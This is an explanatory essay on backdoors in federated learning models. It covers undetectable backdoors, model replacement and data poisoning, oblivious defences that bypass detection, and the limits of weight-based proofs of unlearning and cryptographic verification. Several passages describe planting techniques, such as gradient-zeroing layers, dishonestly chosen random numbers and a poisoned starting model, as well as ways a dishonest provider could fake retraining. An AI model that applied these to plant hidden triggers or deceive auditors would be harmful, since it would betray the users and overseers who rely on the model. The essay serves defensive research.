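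Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This claim is broader than their white-box proof, which doesn't cover deep networks whose layers are all trained. For a global model, it is safer to conclude that inspection may find some backdoors but can't prove there are none.

### Why a malicious client is weaker than a malicious trainer

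The company in this scenario controls the network's design, its initial weights and every training step, but a malicious client controls much less. The server chooses the architecture, so the client can't attach a signature checker, although a large network might have room for one in its existing weights. The server also chooses the initial weights, so if it kept a copy, it would detect the replacement of a random layer that training was supposed to leave unchanged.

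Model replacement reduces this difference, since it lets one client set almost all the weights in a single round. But honest updates then change those weights, and the proofs of undetectability don't cover a backdoor after such changes.

Some backdoors can survive further training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to add a layer to any network so that its outputs stay the same but its gradient is zero for every loss. Fine-tuning by gradient descent would therefore not change the network. In federated learning this would be easy to notice, because every honest client would send an update of zero. Whether the white-box backdoors can survive gradient descent is an open question.

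Clients who only poison their data are even weaker attackers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect data poisoning to leave traces that spectral methods can find, although these methods need access to the data or suitable examples.

The stronger threat applies again if the attacker supplies the starting model. Federated fine-tuning of a language model usually begins with weights that someone else trained, and a backdoor in those weights wouldn't come from any client. Retraining without the malicious clients would begin with the same weights, so it might keep the backdoor.

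### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem of detection. They compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The approach uses an idea from the 1980s that if a program is right about most inputs, its answers on random inputs can reveal the right answer for a particular input.

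A program might add and subtract numbers modulo 100 but be wrong for some inputs. To calculate 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 30, and asks for 7 + 30 and 5 − 30, which gives 37 and 75. The user then asks for 37 + 75 and gets 12. The user never asks for 7 + 5, so an error planted there has no effect. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer also protects against errors elsewhere.

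The same approach may fail for a model whose correct answers follow a linear function $h$, even if $h$ has no constant term. The user would query the model at a random point $u$ and at $x^* - u$, then add the answers, since $h(x^*) = h(u) + h(x^* - u)$. But the second point depends on $x^*$, which the attacker may have chosen. It could lie in a region that the attacker has corrupted, or outside the range of valid inputs.

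Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore choose two random points, $x$ and $x'$, that lie on a straight line with $x^*$. They choose them so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere among the valid inputs. If the points are at distances $r$ and $r'$ from $x^*$, and $f$ is the suspect model, the estimate for $x^*$ is

$$y = (1-\lambda)\,f(x) + \lambda\,f(x'), \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{r - r'}$$

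This extends the line through the model's two outputs back to $x^*$. Suppose the correct output is 2 at $x^*$ and rises by 3 per unit of distance along the line. At distances of 0.4 and 0.8 from $x^*$, the model outputs 3.2 and 4.4. Then $\lambda$ is −1 and the estimate is 2 × 3.2 − 4.4 = 2.0. The method never queries the model at $x^*$ itself, where a backdoored model might output 9.

The user repeats this with many pairs of points and takes the median. If five pairs give estimates of 2.0, 1.9, 14, 2.1 and 2.0, the median is 2.0, and the corrupted estimate of 14 does not affect it.

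An older defence, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also analyse, adds noise to the input and averages the model's answers. The noisy copies all lie close to the original, so an attacker can defeat this defence by corrupting the model's answers everywhere near a chosen input. The newer method uses random points that can be anywhere, and an attacker who corrupted the answers at most of them would ruin the model's accuracy.

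### The guarantee and its price

The theorem for the linear case assumes that valid inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. For $n$ input variables and a target error of $\delta$, it also requires both the suspect model and some linear function $h$ to be within $\delta/20n$ of the correct labels on at least 99% of inputs. The method's answer is then within $\delta$ of $h(x^*)$ for every input $x^*$, including one the attacker chose. The probability of failure falls quickly as the number of queries grows. The method needs neither the weights nor clean data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on $n$. Learning the function from scratch would take at least on the order of $n$ examples.

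The factor of $20n$ is large enough that, with 100 input variables, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 requires a model accurate to within 0.0005 on 99% of inputs. The factor is needed because extending a line through two points magnifies small errors when the points are far from $x^*$ and close to each other. This is usually the case in 100 dimensions, where 99.4% of random points lie in the last 5% of the way from $x^*$ to the boundary.

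If the noise in the labels is harmless, a second version uses some labelled examples to reduce the magnification from about $n$ to about $n^{0.9}$. A third version handles polynomials of degree $d$ with $d+1$ points on each line, but errors can grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$. For a quadratic function of 100 variables, this factor is 160,000 before constants. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that, in a closely related problem, the error must grow at least as fast as a power of $n$ that increases with $d$.

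These methods correct individual answers and leave the model unchanged, so they aren't strictly post-aggregation repair. Another method in the same paper produces a new model, for tasks in which every input variable is −1 or 1. Any function of such variables is a weighted sum of parities, each of which is the product of some of the variables. If every parity in the true function has a substantial weight, a small number of planted errors can't hide one or create a false one. The defender queries the suspect model to find the parities that matter, then measures their weights on trusted examples. The resulting model is almost independent of what the attacker planted.

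If the smallest weight is 0.3, the proof requires the suspect model to have an average squared error of at most $(0.3/6)^2 = 0.0025$. The method covers shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. For some of these, researchers believe that no comparably fast method can learn the function from random examples alone.

A defender can check the suspect model's accuracy with a few random examples but generally has to assume that the labels have the required structure. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, if labels follow no pattern, the answers at other inputs give no information about $x^*$, and removing a backdoor is no easier than learning from scratch. Image classification is far from the cases that the theorems cover. A uniformly random image looks like static, and a model's accuracy on photographs is weak evidence about its answers to static. The paper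 leaves open how to find broader families of functions that occur in real data, and how to use the model's architecture or weights instead of only its answers.

Even when the assumptions hold, the method can erase legitimate exceptions. It guarantees an answer close to $h(x^*)$, which may not be the correct label. Suppose a linear rule predicts a risk score well for 99% of patients, while the rest have a rare disease that the rule doesn't account for. The method would apply the rule to those patients too, even if the global model had learned to score them differently.

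### What the weights don't record

Federated unlearning raises another question: can the final model prove that a removed client's data no longer influence it? Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that it can't. Their argument has four steps:

1. A common definition treats data as unlearned if the model's weights are close to weights that training without those data could have produced.
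2. A training step uses the average gradient of a batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. Gradients of 1 and 3 move a weight exactly as far as gradients of 2 and 2.
3. Training with the removed data and training without them can therefore lead to the same weights.
4. Under the definition, such a model has both learned and unlearned the data. Its owner could claim success without changing anything.

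A training log lists the weights after each step and the batch used for that step, so an auditor can repeat the calculation. But a match within the tolerance for rounding errors shows only that the listed batch could have produced the step, not that it did.

Thudi and colleagues prove that such ambiguous cases exist and demonstrate close matches for individual steps in a small MNIST experiment, but it is less clear how often these cases matter in practice. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) finds that a randomly drawn example is extremely unlikely to be a suitable substitute unless someone has engineered the data. It also cites research showing that exact matches are unrealistic with the limited precision of real computers. The argument therefore shows that weights can't serve as a general proof of unlearning, but some training records may still be useful.

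Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, extend the objection to models that were actually retrained. They define a valid proof of retraining as a record in which an auditor can reproduce every step and no step uses the removed data. A provider can meet both conditions and still choose which of the remaining data to use in each step. Since the remaining data can contain much the same information as the removed data, a dishonest provider can choose data that preserve some of the removed data's influence. If every step used all the remaining data, the provider would have no such choice. In federated learning, this suggests setting the rule for selecting clients and batches before retraining starts.

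These arguments concern a dishonest model owner. A server operator who wants to remove a backdoor has no reason to deceive themselves, but hospitals or a regulator may have to rely on the operator's word. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, notes that providers' honesty often remains in doubt.

Poisoning also differs from privacy in what needs to be proved. The weights don't record which client planted a backdoor, but they determine how the model responds to a trigger, so someone who has the trigger can test that response, even if finding the trigger from the weights would be infeasible. Proof that training used no poisoned examples wouldn't rule out a backdoor. Thudi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the order of clean examples was enough to teach a model unwanted behaviour.

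*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs, because auditors generally can't check definitions of unlearning that rely on a retrained model. Such a test may work for privacy, but if it is run on ordinary inputs, it would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger almost never appears in them.

### Proving that the server followed the procedure

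Thudi and colleagues conclude that a claim of unlearning needs both a procedure that removes the data's influence and evidence that the model's owner ran it. Cryptography can supply that evidence. The server first publishes a commitment to each stored update, a short code that fixes the update's content without revealing it. After the repair, it publishes a commitment to the new model and a zero-knowledge proof that running the agreed program on the committed inputs produced that model.

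*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) credits Eisenhofer and colleagues with the first system for cryptographically verifying learning and unlearning. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds protection against records that swap the removed data for data with similar gradients. *ZK-APEX* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to approximate unlearning, which adjusts a model instead of retraining it.

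For subtraction, a simpler tool may be enough. Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues point out that some commitments let others check that the server correctly subtracted an update from the total. As a toy version, let the commitment to a number $a$ be $3^a$. Updates of 1, 1 and 4 have the commitments 3, 3 and 81. Their product is 729, or $3^6$, which matches the sum of the updates, 6. Dividing 729 by 81 gives 9, or $3^2$, the commitment to the correct sum without the third client. (A real scheme also adds random masks, because anyone could work out that 81 stands for 4.)

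Correct subtraction is still not a successful repair. In the earlier one-weight example, a flawless proof of the subtraction would confirm the wrong weight.

Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues compare cryptographic proofs with two other kinds of evidence about the procedure. Trusted hardware runs the repair in a protected part of a processor, which signs a report on the code it loaded. A shared ledger stores fingerprints of each step so that nobody can secretly change the record.

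| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | The agreed program produced the new model from the committed inputs | Large proofs and long computation, especially for large models |
| Trusted hardware | A genuine protected processor loaded the expected code | Little memory, and possible interference while the code runs |
| Shared ledger | Nobody has altered the record of what happened | No proof that the recorded calculations were correct |

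Federated retraining also happens on the clients' devices, so each client would have to prove that it had trained correctly. Such proofs could stop model replacement, because scaling up an update isn't part of the agreed program. They wouldn't stop data poisoning, since an attacker can run the right program on doctored data. They also couldn't show that the server had removed the right clients.

The proof must also cover random choices. The cosine backdoor comes entirely from random numbers chosen dishonestly, so a company could plant it and still prove that it had run the right algorithm on the right data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, that the company prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers generate them together. They also warn that producing a proof takes considerably more work than training.

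Proving that a repair procedure was followed establishes something about the repaired model only if a theorem connects the two. Retraining comes closest to providing this connection, because it excludes the removed clients by construction, provided the starting model is clean and nobody can manipulate the random choices. The parity-based method also has such a theorem for tasks that meet its assumptions, but pruning and fine-tuning have none for ordinary neural networks.
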